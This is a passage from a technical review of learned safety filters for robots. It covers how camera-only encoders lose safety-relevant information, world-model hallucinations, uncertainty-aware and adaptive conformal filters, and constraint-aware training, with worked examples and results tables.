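One remedy for an estimation gap is to add the missing sensor. Kim and colleagues instead used the infrared camera only during training. Their third wax model took colour images as input but was trained to reproduce both the colour and the infrared images. With the filter built on this model, the robot lifted the pan in all 20 trials without infrared input.

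The third model's extra training did not give the filter more information about the wax's temperature. Its encoder removed only 15% of the uncertainty about the label, no more than the ordinary camera-only encoder. The model's predictions of future safety did improve, from an F1 score of 0.899 to 0.943, compared with 0.986 for the model with infrared input. The team thinks the extra training helped the model capture the effects of actions, such as how lifting the pan reduces the risk.

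The tradeoff was that the filter intervened early and erratically. On the infrared scale, where wax overheats at 0.75, it lifted the pan at 0.52 on average, compared with 0.70 for the filter with infrared input. If brightness rises in proportion to temperature, these values correspond to about 67°C and 71°C. The spread of its interventions was also almost three times as wide. The filter would therefore interfere with a cook trying to keep the wax just below the limit.

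Tan and colleagues offer a reason why training a model to predict a sensor's readings can make it keep more information than giving it those readings as input. A probe could not recover an object's stiffness at all from a model that received touch data but had to predict only its own future latents. The probe explained 43% of the variation in stiffness when a model had to predict touch without receiving it. Stiffness hardly changes how an object moves, so keeping information about it helps only a model that must predict contact forces. On recordings from a real robot, however, a model that received only images and had to predict force gave no usable readout of force; training can make an encoder keep information about a quantity only if the input contains some.

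*Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters* runs into the same limit on a wheeled robot that moves around a person. 

In that 2026 paper, a camera-only filter learns to imitate a teacher filter that has the true positions of the robot, the obstacles and the person. The imitation can work only for quantities that can be inferred from the last few images, such as the person's motion while the person is in view.

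A theorem sets a ceiling on what any such training can achieve. Majumdar, Mei and Pacelli (2022), in *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Robot Control*, prove that the information a sensor provides limits the performance of every possible policy, however large the network or clever the training. Suppose a robot has to decide once whether to lift a pan, and lifting is right in half of all cases. With no sensor it succeeds half of the time. With a sensor that provides I bits about which case it is in, its success rate p must satisfy

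1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) ≤ I

A policy can be right at most about 77% of the time with 0.221 bits of information, and about 97% of the time with 0.801 bits. Engineers cannot use the probe's results in this formula for a real robot, because the formula requires the true amount of information and a probe gives only a lower bound.

The ceiling also depends on the task. If one fixed sequence of actions always succeeds, a robot with a very poor sensor can still do well. This fits the wax result, since a robot that lifts every pan early will never overheat the wax, whatever its camera shows.

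To address the prediction gap, Kim and colleagues used conformal calibration and left the world models unchanged. The same 12% target gave a threshold of 0.02 for the camera-only model and 0.24 for the model with touch. After calibration, the two robots spilled equally often with a full bottle, but the camera-only robot refused more harmless pours. With an empty bottle, where every pour is harmless, the robot with touch completed 60% of its pours, while the camera-only robot completed 18%, refusing 41 of 50.

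### Information that the encoder drops

In the wax task, the colour image lacked the temperature, but an encoder can also lose information that its input contains. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* isolates this effect on a simulated cart and pole by scrambling the true state before the encoder receives it. The scrambling is reversible, so it removes no information. With one layer of scrambling, a controller using a world model trained only to predict its own latents still solved the task. With two or three layers, the controller failed, and probes recovered the physical state less accurately.

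A better encoder could keep safety information that the current one loses, but fixing a missing sensor takes new hardware. To tell how much an encoder's losses hurt a safety filter, Mootz and colleagues measure the filter's conservatism, the share of safe actions that it refuses.

### The overlap

A latent filter cannot distinguish a safe state from an unsafe one if both have the same latent. Latents are continuous, so two recorded moments almost never have exactly the same one. Mootz and colleagues therefore group similar latents into cells and divide each cell further by similar actions. A transition is a state together with the action taken there and its outcome. The overlap is the share of safe recorded transitions whose cell also contains an unsafe transition.

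They prove that this share is a minimum cost for any filter that gives one decision per cell. Suppose 100 safe transitions and 21 unsafe ones fall into three cells:

| Cell | Safe transitions | Unsafe transitions |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 0 |
| B | 30 | 1 |
| C | 10 | 20 |

A filter that accepts no unsafe transition must refuse everything in cells B and C, including 40 safe transitions, so the overlap is 0.40. The same argument proves the general case. The filter must refuse every transition in any cell that contains an unsafe one, including the safe transitions in that cell. Refusing only those cells therefore refuses the fewest safe transitions possible.

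The fiber defect would be useless for this comparison. If safety is a yes-or-no label, the defect reaches its maximum as soon as one safe and one unsafe state share a latent, so almost every imperfect encoder gets the same score.

The overlap depends on the size of the cells. In cell B, a single unsafe transition rules out 30 safe ones. If each cell were small enough to contain only one transition, the overlap would be zero for every encoder. The overlap can therefore be used to compare encoders at the same cell size, but it is meaningless as an absolute score.

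### A maze with a movable block

Mootz and colleagues tested the measure in a simulated U-shaped maze, where a planner pushes a ball towards a goal. A block sits in a random part of the corridor. It appears in the camera image but not in the ball's position and speed readings, much as a real robot knows its joint angles but needs a camera to find an obstacle. Each action consists of five pushes, and when the filter refuses an action, the ball brakes. An action counts as unsafe if the ball touches a wall or the block during the pushes or the braking that follows. The data came from 3,000 episodes of random actions, and about 17% of the actions were unsafe.

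The team compared three places where the safety labels can enter:

- In the first design, a classifier learns from the labels on top of the planner's latent, and the world model stays as it is.
- In the second, the world model also has to predict the safety label while it trains, so the planner and the filter share a latent that the labels helped to form.
- In the third, a separate encoder learns from the safety labels alone. The filter uses this encoder's latent, and the planner keeps its own.

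Every filter used a conformal threshold with a 2% level. To test directly for the block, the team also created 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position. The same action was unsafe in one scene of each pair and safe in the other.

| | Classifier on the planner's latent | Labels in world-model training | Separate safety encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 0.96–0.97 | 0.94–0.96 | 0.44–0.46 |
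| Safe actions refused | 30% | 32% | 16% |
| Unsafe actions accepted | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Unsafe actions accepted, block only | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |
| Scene pairs judged correctly | 0% | 10% | 86% |

The planner's latent had lost the information about the block. The two scenes of a pair were about 100,000 times closer together in that latent than scenes from different pairs. The filter always made the same decision for both scenes, refusing the action in 484 pairs and accepting it in the other 116.

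The world model came from Toso and colleagues and included their extra training task of inferring the robot's actions. That task did not make the encoder keep information about the block, since pushing the ball never moves the block.

Adding the safety labels to the world model's training changed little, and the reason is unclear. The team trained this design only once, with a weight of one on the safety term, so a heavier weight might have produced a different latent.

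The figures above use 100 latent cells, but the separate encoder also had the lowest overlap with 50 and 200. With 50 cells, its overlap was just over 0.5, while the other two were close to 1. With 200, its overlap was 0.37 and the others were around 0.8.

The filters used trained classifiers on the exact latent rather than its cell, so they could separate transitions within a cell. This is why the first filter refused 30% of safe actions and not 96%. The refusal rate also depends on how easily a small classifier can use its input. The same kind of classifier refused 26% of safe actions when given the true state, including the block's position, but only 16% when given the separate encoder's latent. The true state contains everything the filter needs, so the rate must be lower because the latent arranges the information in a form that is easier for the classifier to use.

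### Why the same guarantee hides different misses

All three filters let through about 2% of unsafe actions, as calibration promised, but the first filter accepted more than 15% of the unsafe actions that the block caused. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* 

separates two kinds of promise. In the terms of that 2025 paper, a marginal guarantee holds on average over all cases, while a conditional guarantee has to hold for each kind of case. Standard conformal calibration gives the marginal kind.

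A filter can meet the 2% level on average and still do badly on the block. In an invented example, the block causes one unsafe action in ten and the walls cause the rest. A filter that accepts 15% of the block cases and 0.5% of the wall cases accepts 0.1 × 15% + 0.9 × 0.5% = 1.95% overall. The wall rate can be low because the walls never move, so the ball's position and speed are enough to predict most collisions with them.

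An engineer could calibrate on block cases alone, but a threshold strict enough to refuse the 116 dangerous scenes that the first filter accepted would also refuse their harmless counterparts.

### Running the planner with each filter

The team then let the planner steer the ball in 150 episodes with each filter. The first two columns below cover only the 109 episodes in which the start and the goal lay on the same side of the block. The contacts cover all 150.

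| Filter | Goals reached | Stopped before the goal | Wall contacts | Block contacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 0% | 37% | 11% |
| Classifier on the true state | 74% | 22% | 3% | 0% |
| Classifier on the planner's latent | 39% | 61% | 1% | 3% |
| Labels in world-model training | 32% | 68% | 0% | 1% |
| Separate safety encoder | 72% | 22% | 6% | 1% |

With the separate encoder, the planner reached as many goals as it did with no filter, and far fewer episodes ended in a collision. The other two learned designs avoided collisions largely by stopping the ball.

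The separate encoder's filter allowed wall contacts in 6% of episodes, compared with 1% and 0% for the other two designs. A ball that keeps moving has more chances to hit a wall, which may explain part of the difference. The conformal bound does not cover this experiment, because the team calibrated on random actions and a planner proposes different ones. The separate encoder's filter also used the classifier trained together with its encoder, while the other two used the common small classifier.

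These results come from one simulated maze and one world model. *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models* (Tabbara, Yang and colleagues, 2025) provides related evidence from other simulations, including a humanoid robot that puts an apple in a bowl and a car that drives past hazards. It compares filters whose vision network stayed fixed with filters whose vision network kept learning from the safety objective. The extra learning reduced the number of failures in 16 of 18 comparisons, but it also made filters more cautious. In the hazard-driving task, five of the six networks reached the goal less often afterwards. Changing the vision network also created a mismatch with the existing world model, which still predicted the old latents. A separate encoder avoids that problem.

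Tabbara and colleagues also found that a network good at recognising failures does not always make a good filter. One version of the vision network DINOv2 was among the best at recognising failures on three tasks but did not produce the safest filter on any of them.

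## When the learned dynamics are wrong

The filter can fail even when the encoder keeps everything that a safety rule needs. The filter computes V from futures that a world model predicts, and the recordings used to train that model can't cover every situation a robot might meet.

### Escapes that exist only in the model

Seo and colleagues demonstrate the problem with a simulated car that must avoid a circle and a rectangle. Their recordings contain no drive into the rectangle. When the car steered toward it, the world model predicted that the car would reach the rectangle and then jump to a safe spot elsewhere in the picture. Researchers call this a hallucination because the predicted scene looks ordinary but the real system would not end up there.

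The jump happens because the dynamics network learns only from recorded transitions, so every latent it learned to output came from a recorded scene. In an unfamiliar situation, it still outputs a latent, usually one that resembles those from recorded scenes. The recordings contain no car inside the rectangle, so the model predicts a car outside it.

Because V takes the best outcome over all actions, a single error of this kind is enough to make a hopeless state count as safe. Suppose a car will hit an obstacle whether it steers left, steers right or goes straight. The model correctly predicts a crash, with a V of −1, for steering left and going straight. But it wrongly predicts an open road, with a V of 1, for a right turn, which is missing from the recordings. The state's V is therefore 1, and the backup policy, which picks the action with the highest V, would turn right.

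Checking whether the predicted latent looks familiar misses many of these errors. Seo and colleagues tested this check using recordings of a car that never entered the failure region. With a detector that estimated how common each latent was in the recordings, the resulting filter classified 44% of unsafe states as safe. This fell to 12% when the detector also used the action.

*MEND* (Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues, 2026) calls a predicted state hallucinated if the real system could not reach it from the current state with the chosen action. To detect such states, the paper uses a network trained on real transitions. Random noise is added to the true next latent, and the network learns to move it back, given the current latent. When the network receives a predicted latent instead, it outputs a correction for each image patch, and large corrections signal a hallucination.

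The detector scored a bad prediction above a good one 80% of the time in a simulated room with a wall and 69% of the time in a maze, compared with 50% for guessing. Alrasheed and colleagues also used the corrections to repair predictions, but this reduced the error by only 6.4% and 3.0%, respectively. They explain that part of the error moves the prediction to another valid future. For example, a model that overestimates a cart's brakes might predict that the cart will be half a metre further from the wall than it really will be. Harder braking could have put the cart there, so the detector has no basis for flagging the prediction.

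### Gaps in the recordings

*Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (Hansen and Wang, 2026) attributes hallucinations mainly to sparse training data. Hansen and Wang trained a 350-million-parameter model on 200 simulated tasks, ranging from robot arms to arcade games. Some errors began in the encoder. Given a maze absent from its training data, the encoder could place the ball and the goal correctly but surround them with the walls of a different maze. Other predictions hardly changed when the action changed. In the game Pong, the model sometimes predicted that the ball would jump back into play after a point.

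The team found three warning signals that need no labels. The first is the distance between a predicted latent and the latent produced by decoding it into an image and encoding that image again. The second is the spread between predictions that start from different random noise. The model builds each prediction in several small steps, and the third signal is how much the prediction still changes in the later steps. Each signal had a rank correlation of about 0.8 with the loss of image quality on 9,000 held-out sequences.

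That measure of quality covers the whole image, while safety may depend on a small part of it, such as the few pixels that change when a glass tips over. The signals therefore show where a model is generally unreliable. Using them in a filter would still require evidence that they rise before the particular failures the filter has to prevent.

### Treating the unfamiliar as a failure

Seo and colleagues built a filter, UNISafe, that treats missing knowledge as a safety constraint. It uses an ensemble of five small networks (ten for the car), trained on the same recordings from different random starting values. Each predicts the next latent from the current latent and the action. The networks learn similar predictions where the recordings contain many similar examples, but tend to disagree elsewhere because nothing in the training makes their predictions match.

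Predictions can also be spread out because the outcome is partly random. To separate this from missing knowledge, each network outputs a probability distribution over the next latent, and the filter computes

u = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction)

where H is a form of entropy. Suppose a sweet can roll left or right. If two networks both give each direction 50%, the average prediction has an entropy of 1 bit and so does each network's own prediction, so u is 0. If one network gives left 100% and the other gives right 100%, the average still has 1 bit but each network has 0, so u is 1. Only the second case shows a lack of knowledge.

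UNISafe then replaces the margin function with

min( ℓ(z), κ(ε − u) )

where ε is a threshold and κ is a positive scaling factor. A movement with u above ε gets a negative margin, exactly as a toppled block would. The rest of the calculation of V stays the same. The backup policy therefore learns to steer away from unfamiliar movements several steps ahead, as it does with known failures.

The usual conformal rule for choosing ε needs examples of the unfamiliar situations the filter should catch, which nobody has, so Seo and colleagues calibrate on familiar recordings instead. For a robot playing Jenga, they held out 30 recordings and found, for each, the value that u stayed below in 90% of its steps. They set the threshold to the 28th smallest of these 30 values. If a new recording comes from the same source, there is at least a 90% chance that at least 90% of its steps fall below the threshold.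 This guarantee limits false alarms in familiar situations, but not how many dangerous unfamiliar movements the filter passes.

On the car whose recordings never entered the failure region, UNISafe still classified only 5% of unsafe states as safe, but raising its threshold by 0.3 increased that share to 56%. In a second test, the training data were 1,000 careful drives around a circular obstacle and 50 random ones. From 181 difficult starting states, UNISafe's backup policy kept the car safe in 82% of cases, compared with 63% for the ordinary latent filter.

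In another simulation, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. Without a filter, it failed in 41% of 1,000 runs. The ordinary latent filter reduced this to 30% and UNISafe to 20%. UNISafe overrode 38% of actions, compared with 7% for the ordinary filter, and 8% of its runs ended without either success or failure.

The Jenga experiment used a real robot arm and 720 training recordings, 90 of which ended in failure. The team replayed 50 action sequences that had toppled the tower. The tower fell in 82% of replays with the ordinary filter and in 8% with UNISafe. To make the comparison fairer, the team had set the ordinary filter to intervene earlier, at a V of 0.2 instead of 0.05.

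UNISafe also halts the robot and requests human help if the backup action has a u above the threshold. In tests on Jenga, the arm kept working when the target block changed colour but halted when the scene looked very different from the recordings.

### Predictors that agree on a wrong answer

The members of an ensemble disagree on unfamiliar inputs, but they can agree on a wrong prediction when the input is familiar but its result is not. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) shows this with a car that enters a slippery zone, where it moves 1.5 times as fast as in the recordings. The camera image and steering commands are ordinary, so all members predict the recorded speed. Their disagreement stayed below the threshold until the car crashed.

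ACoFi, an earlier adaptive filter, also failed in this test. It becomes more cautious when the learned V differs from the value computed from its own next step. Both values came from training inside the same wrong world model, so they matched for several steps while the car was already moving too fast.

Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (*Biased Dreams*, 2026) found a related weakness in long predictions. They trained world models on four simulated robot tasks, had each model predict 50 steps ahead, then ran the same actions in the simulator and compared the body positions. From unfamiliar starting states, disagreement among the ensemble's networks started high but soon fell to the level seen from familiar states, while the position error kept growing. The predicted states had drifted towards regions that the training data covered well, where the networks agree. The models also predicted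 higher rewards than the simulator gave.

This undermines filters that check only the end of an imagined sequence. UNISafe is less vulnerable because V keeps the lowest margin along the whole path, so an early alarm still counts after disagreement has fallen. However, Berger and colleagues also found that prediction errors can grow from familiar starting states while disagreement stays low throughout, in which case V has no early alarm to keep.

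### Adjusting to observed errors

Cao and Bansal use the world model's prediction error, which does not depend on the ensemble. At each step, this is the distance between the next latent the model predicts and the latent the encoder computes from the image that actually arrives. The error rose sharply when the car entered the slippery zone.

The filter uses the model's recent prediction errors to set a radius q around the next predicted latent, and the lowest V within that region determines whether it intervenes. If the model has been accurate, the region is small and the filter behaves almost like an ordinary one. On the slippery road, the region grew to include states close to the obstacle, so the backup policy took over in time.

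The team sets the radius with adaptive conformal inference, which updates the target error rate after every step:

α_next = α_now + λ(α − miss)

Here, miss is 1 if the last error exceeded the radius and 0 otherwise. The radius is set so that a share 1 − α_now of past errors fall below it. With α at 0.2 and λ at 0.05, a miss lowers α_now by 0.04, which makes the radius larger, and a step without a miss raises α_now by 0.01. These changes cancel out when one step in five is a miss. After T steps, the share of misses is within 17/T of 0.2 for any sequence of data, even if the road changes halfway through.

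In practice, the filter also needs a maximum radius, because a very large region would contain latents that correspond to no real scene. Cao and Bansal set the maximum from calibration recordings, so the guarantee again requires new runs to resemble old ones. For their hardware settings, the theorem gives at least a 75% chance that the error exceeds the radius in at most a fraction 0.45 + 17/T of the steps in a run of T steps. For a run of 170 steps, or about 11 seconds, that allows misses in 55% of the steps. The bound covers only how often the observed latent lies outside the region, so the misses could be concentrated in the second when the robot knocks something over.

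The experiments support the method better than the theorem does. In hardware tests, a robot arm used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. Cao and Bansal replayed successful and failed throws in 480 runs, using four filters. When the arm jerked the tomato out, their filter and UNISafe rescued many of the failed throws, while the ordinary latent filter and ACoFi rescued few. When the camera images arrived ten steps (two-thirds of a second) late, their filter rescued twice as many throws as the best of the others.

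The tradeoff was different for a simulated arm placing a globe on a shelf beside a vase. With a changed time step or delayed images, UNISafe had the fewest failures but often stalled because it repeatedly classified the arm's current state as unfamiliar and therefore unsafe. The adaptive filter had more failures but finished the task more often. It could let the arm move back through unfamiliar states and return control to the policy.

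Searching for the lowest V slowed each step on the hardware to 40 milliseconds, about twice as long as with the other filters but within the 67 milliseconds available. A more serious limitation is that the filter reacts only to errors that have already happened. It may help on a road that stays slippery, but it can't correct for an error before the first push brings down a tower.

### Planning with room for error

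Before the robot moves, SLS², the planner in *Pixels to Proofs*, calculates how far its calibrated error region for a single prediction could grow over a whole plan. This gives a set of possible latents around each planned step. Together these sets form a tube, and the whole tube must satisfy the constraint.

The planner also chooses how the robot will correct deviations, which keeps the tube narrow. Suppose each one-step prediction of a cart's position can be wrong by up to 5 centimetres. Without corrections, the error could reach 50 centimetres after ten steps. If the controller halves any existing deviation at each step, the total stays below 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + ... = 10 centimetres, so the plan needs only 10 centimetres of extra clearance from the wall.

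The theorem gives a probability of at least 1 − δ that the true latents stay inside the tube for all T steps of one plan. The planner allows each step an error rate of δ/T, which is 1% when δ is 10% and the plan has ten steps. But the robot makes a new plan after every action, and the recorded cube episodes lasted up to 100 steps. Adding up 1% over 100 steps gives 100%, so the same argument gives no guarantee for an entire episode of that length. For the rope task, δ was 40%, which leaves only a 60% guarantee for a single plan.

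Staying inside the tube is safe only if the constraint checker is right about the latents there. The checker is calibrated separately, on images of violations, so its guarantee holds only for similar violations. The planner must also keep the tube inside a region that contains about 90% of the calibration latents.

In simulation, the team tested SLS² on a two-joint arm with a forbidden range of joint angles, a gripper that had to carry a cube without rising above 9 centimetres, and two arms that had to move a rope over an obstacle. For each task, the table shows the share of about 35 runs that satisfied the constraint.

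| Task | SLS² | Same planner without tubes | Latent safety filter | No constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-joint arm | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Cube | 94% | 31% | 0% | 0% |
| Rope | 100% | 69% | 37% | 54% |

The cube and rope results suggest that allowing for prediction error accounted for the difference, since the planner without tubes used the same constraint checker. This caution lowered the success rate on the rope task, where SLS² reached the goal in 89% of runs and the unconstrained planner in all of them. Thirty-five runs without a violation are compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 8%.

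Planning took 0.36 seconds per step for the cube and 0.65 seconds for the rope, but both tasks were recorded at 20 steps per second. The team ran only its unconstrained planner on real arms, so nobody has yet shown the safety results on hardware.

SLS² can also miss the kind of hallucination that UNISafe targets. For the cube and rope, it uses the same error region for every state and action, so the region is no larger when an action is unfamiliar. If the model then predicts a jump to a familiar latent, the prediction also passes the calibration-region check.

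### Errors that do not appear in the latent

All of these methods depend on errors leaving a trace in the latent or the predictions. If the encoder drops a quantity completely, that quantity can cause a failure while every prediction is correct, as in the example of the two carts with identical latents. Other errors leave a trace that is too faint. In Mootz and colleagues' maze, moving the block barely changed the planner's latent, so an unexpected move of the block would produce almost no prediction error.

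Encoder errors are a further problem for Cao and Bansal's method, which treats the encoder's output as the truth. If the encoder replaces an unfamiliar maze with a familiar one, the model may predict movement through the wrong maze, and the encoder's output may match that prediction. The encoder also receives the predicted latent as an input along with the image, which could bring its output closer to the prediction.

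The calibration can fail even when the errors are visible. Suppose a model's error is a single number that follows a bell curve, and an engineer sets a limit that 1% of errors exceed. If wear on a gripper then doubles the typical error, about 20% of errors exceed the limit. Over a plan of ten steps with independent errors, the chance that at least one error exceeds the limit rises from about 10% to 89%. SLS² would keep using the old limit. The adaptive filter would enlarge its radius, but only up to a maximum set from the old recordings.

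The filter itself can cause such a change, since Cao and Bansal's calibration recordings may contain none of the recovery movements it triggers. Seo and colleagues point out that a model can also be wrong even about situations that resemble its recordings. They claim a statistical guarantee only for recognising familiar transitions, not for the complete filter.

### Collecting the missing data

Better recordings can prevent some errors in the learned dynamics. In Seo and colleagues' car experiment, with 50 random drives, UNISafe classified states with a balanced accuracy of 93%, compared with 84% for the ordinary filter. With 500 random drives, both reached 97%.

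In Hansen and Wang's training data, twenty tasks supplied 26% of the images and another twenty supplied 0.7%. Hansen and Wang retrained the model on the same recordings but sampled all tasks equally. The warning signals fell and the predicted images became more accurate.

For each of ten unfamiliar tasks, the model simulated several action sequences, and the robot carried out and recorded the one with the highest predicted hallucination. After the model was trained on 50 of these recordings per task, a planner using it scored 0.325 on a scale from 0 to 1, up from 0.276. Training on recordings of random actions instead lowered the score to 0.228, while recordings of expert policies or human players raised it to 0.362.

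This exploration sends the robot to the places that UNISafe is built to avoid. Hansen and Wang worked entirely in simulators, where a collision does no damage. A physical robot that deliberately explores where its model predicts worst would need some other protection while it collects the data.

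## Training a constraint into the representation

Better recordings improve a latent only in the ways that its training rewards. A world model can be trained on thousands of images containing a movable block and still leave the block out of its latent if encoding it does not improve the training score. Engineers can change what training rewards by adding safety labels to the objective that shapes the state code, or by learning an action code in which most entries stand for safe movements.

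### Cost labels in the training loss

Researchers who train robots by trial and error usually express a constraint as a cost. At each step, the robot receives a reward for progress on the task and a cost, such as 1 if it touched a hazard and 0 if it did not. The policy should collect as much reward as possible while keeping its average total cost below a set limit.

To make a latent carry information about cost, engineers train an extra network, a cost predictor, that estimates the cost of a step from the latent. The training loss of the world model then has the form

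loss = observation error + reward error + dynamics error + w × cost error

For a yes-or-no cost, the cost error is the negative logarithm of the probability the predictor gave the true outcome. If the robot hits a hazard, the error is 2.3 if the predictor gave a collision a 10% probability and 0.1 if it gave 90%. Training reduces this error by adjusting both the cost predictor and the encoder beneath it, whereas training a classifier on a frozen latent leaves the encoder unchanged. The weight w sets how much accuracy the encoder loses elsewhere to predict cost.

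*Safe Reinforcement Learning From Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation* presents Safe SLAC, a version of this for camera images in which a latent model predicts both rewards and safety violations. Feasibility-consistent representation learning, a 2024 method, trains the encoder with a smoother safety signal because the raw signal is too sparse to teach it much.

SafeDreamer, which Huang and colleagues introduced in 2023, adds cost prediction to a world model and trains the policy on imagined sequences. Every imagined step has a predicted reward and a predicted cost, so the policy can learn from collisions that never happen. To keep the cost within the budget b, SafeDreamer uses a variant of the Lagrangian method. The policy maximises

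R − λ(C − b)

where R is the expected reward and C the expected cost. The multiplier λ is a price for cost. It rises while C is above the budget and falls, though never below zero, while C is under it.

Suppose a car can drive fast, with a reward of 20 and a cost of 14, or carefully, with a reward of 15 and a cost of 8, and the budget is 10. At λ = 0.5, fast driving scores 20 − 0.5 × 4 = 18 and careful driving scores 15 + 0.5 × 2 = 16, so the policy drives fast. The cost exceeds the budget, so λ rises until, above about 0.83, careful driving scores better. The cost then drops below the budget and λ falls. A policy that drives fast one time in three has an average cost of 10 and satisfies the constraint, even though a third of its drives exceed the budget.

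In these methods, "constrained" means that training applies a penalty with an adjustable weight to the policy. Nothing blocks a particular action, and the predicted cost cannot reflect anything that the latent omits.

The penalty for breaking a constraint can be hard to set well. Theile, Dirnberger and colleagues (2024) compared Lagrangian methods with unconstrained ones in *Action Mapping for Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Environments with Constraints*, on two simulated tasks that used states rather than learned latents. On a robot arm, the Lagrangian method broke the constraints less often than the unconstrained one and earned about the same reward. On an aircraft that had to collect targets between obstacles, it broke them only slightly less often and barely learned to collect targets.

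### Why labels helped on cartpole and not in the maze

In Mootz and colleagues' cartpole experiments, a safety term in the training loss made small encoders keep the cart's position. In their maze study, adding safety labels to the world model's training barely changed the latent. They give no firm explanation for the maze result, but differences between the two set-ups could account for it.

The cartpole term trained the encoder to preserve the cart's position itself. Every training example contained that position, so an encoder that dropped it was penalized on every example. The maze labels recorded only whether an action ended in contact. Because walls caused most contacts, an encoder could predict most of the labels without representing the block.

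A rough calculation shows that information about the block adds little to predicting the safety labels. About 17% of the maze actions were unsafe, which gives the labels an uncertainty of 0.66 bits. Suppose the block caused one in ten of the unsafe actions and the encoder could predict every wall contact. The remaining uncertainty would be about 0.12 bits, so the encoder could remove roughly four-fifths of the uncertainty without keeping any information about the block. The small gain from encoding the block competes with the errors in observation, dynamics and reward, or whatever other terms the loss contains.

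The inputs also differed, since the cartpole encoders received the cart's position as one of four numbers, while the maze encoder first had to find the block in an image.

The separate safety encoder kept the block using the same labels, so the problem seems to be competition between objectives rather than a shortage of labels. The maze result is weak evidence that such labels cannot work, because the shared design was trained only once. The cartpole result, from 60 encoders, is much firmer, but cartpole is a far easier problem.

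### An added signal of how near failure is

Engineers can compute a safety signal separately and give it to the policy, rather than rely on an encoder to keep the right information. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (Mani, Mai and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach to correct a common fault of learning by trial and error, in which heavy penalties early in training make an agent overestimate danger everywhere and stop exploring.

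They illustrate the fault with a small grid world in which an agent must cross an island without stepping into water. A standard learning agent ended up moving back and forth between two or three cells near its starting point, so it stayed safe but never reached the goal. When they added one number to its input, the distance to the nearest water, the agent learned to tell risky cells from harmless ones and solved the task.

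A real robot has no such number, so Mani and colleagues train a network to estimate one from experience. After each episode, they label every visited state with the number of steps before the next failure. If no failure followed, the label is the horizon, the largest number of steps the network can predict. The network outputs a probability for each range of steps and is trained to give a high probability to the range containing the label. Suppose the agent has passed through similar states ten times. Three times it failed two steps later, once five steps later, and six times it stayed safe. The best output is then 30% for two steps, 10% for five and 60% for the horizon.

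The policy receives these probabilities alongside its usual input. When that input is camera images, the method attaches the probabilities to the image encoder's output. Each probability has a stated meaning, so a person can read this part of the representation even when the rest is opaque.

Mani and colleagues added the signal to several existing methods. The table shows its effect on constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which is designed to keep the expected cost within the budget at every update. The results are averages over five training runs.

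| Task | Measure | CPO | CPO with the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot hand turning a pen | Reward | 4,154 | 7,176 |
| | Failures during training | 6,667 | 4,797 |
| Driving in traffic | Success rate | 8.8% | 47% |
| | Total cost during training | 2,715 | 1,997 |
| Reaching a goal among hazards | Reward | 6.25 | 11.63 |
| | Cost per 100 steps | 1.61 | 1.49 |
| Pressing buttons among hazards | Reward | 0.91 | 2.21 |
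| | Cost per 100 steps | 1.64 | 1.53 |

The signal improved reward more reliably than safety. On the goal task, reward rose by 86% and the cost rate fell by 7%. Success in the driving runs varied widely, with a mean of 47% and a standard deviation of 34 percentage points.

With a colour camera in place of distance sensors, the reward on the goal task rose from 2.5 to 8.1 and the cost rate fell from 2.0 to 1.7 per 100 steps, a drop of 15%. Mani and colleagues report a drop of 30%, which matches the reduction in the part of the rate above 1.

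A distribution over steps to failure helped, but a single number for the probability of failure under the current policy did not. The team's explanation is that CPO already estimates this probability when it predicts future cost. The distribution helped most when the network learned from the whole history of the agent's behaviour and not only from its latest policy. A network trained on the button task also sped up learning on the goal task, even when the team froze its weights.

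The labels depend on what earlier policies did, while V, the safety value from the earlier cart example, depends on the best action available. If the early drivers of that cart always braked too late, a cart two metres from the wall at 1 metre per second would be labelled dangerous, although it needs only 25 centimetres to stop. The opposite error, classifying an unsafe state as safe, is more serious. Mani and colleagues describe a long one-way track that ends in an unsafe state. Failure is already certain at the entrance but lies beyond the horizon, so the network classifies the entrance as safe. The signal also doesn't rule out any action, so any limit on cost still comes from the underlying learning method.

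### A code for actions, learned from low-cost behaviour

Training can also build a constraint into the representation of actions. With a latent action space, the policy outputs a code, and a decoder turns the code into a movement. If the decoder produces only safe movements, any code the policy outputs will result in a safe movement.

*Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Koirala, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) builds such a code from a fixed set of recordings, without letting the robot practise. It uses a conditional variational autoencoder, in which an encoder compresses a state and the action taken there into 32 numbers, and a decoder rebuilds the action from the state and those numbers. Training also pulls the codes towards a standard bell curve centred on zero, so that a code drawn at random from that curve can be decoded into a plausible action.

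The recordings contain safe and unsafe behaviour. Koirala and colleagues train on all of them but give each recorded action a weight:

weight = exp( 2 × (V_c(s) − Q_c(s, a)) )

V_c(s) is the estimated future cost from state s, and Q_c(s, a) is the estimated future cost after taking action a in s. If a state has an expected cost of 3, an action that leads to a cost of 2 gets a weight of about 7.4, and an action that leads to a cost of 4 gets about 0.14. The decoder therefore imitates the lower-cost action about 55 times as strongly. For the driving simulator, transitions above a small cost threshold got a weight of zero.

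The method produces two policies. The conservative one draws codes at random from a small box around zero, with each of a code's 32 numbers between −0.25 and 0.25. The reward-seeking one adds an encoder that learns which code in the box leads to the most reward, while the decoder stays frozen. The box size is the safety setting. A wider box gives the second policy more actions to choose from, and in the team's driving test both its reward and its cost rose.

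Here "constrained" means that codes near zero usually decode into actions that resemble recorded actions with low safety penalties. The method never checks the decoded action against a rule.

Koirala and colleagues reversed the roles, training the decoder to favour high reward and letting the additional encoder search for low cost. With a small box, the encoder could hardly reduce the cost. With a larger one, it reduced the cost but lost reward. The decoder's training objective determines what it produces near the centre of the latent space, and a later search inside a small box cannot add what the decoder has not learned.

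### Two tests of the same method

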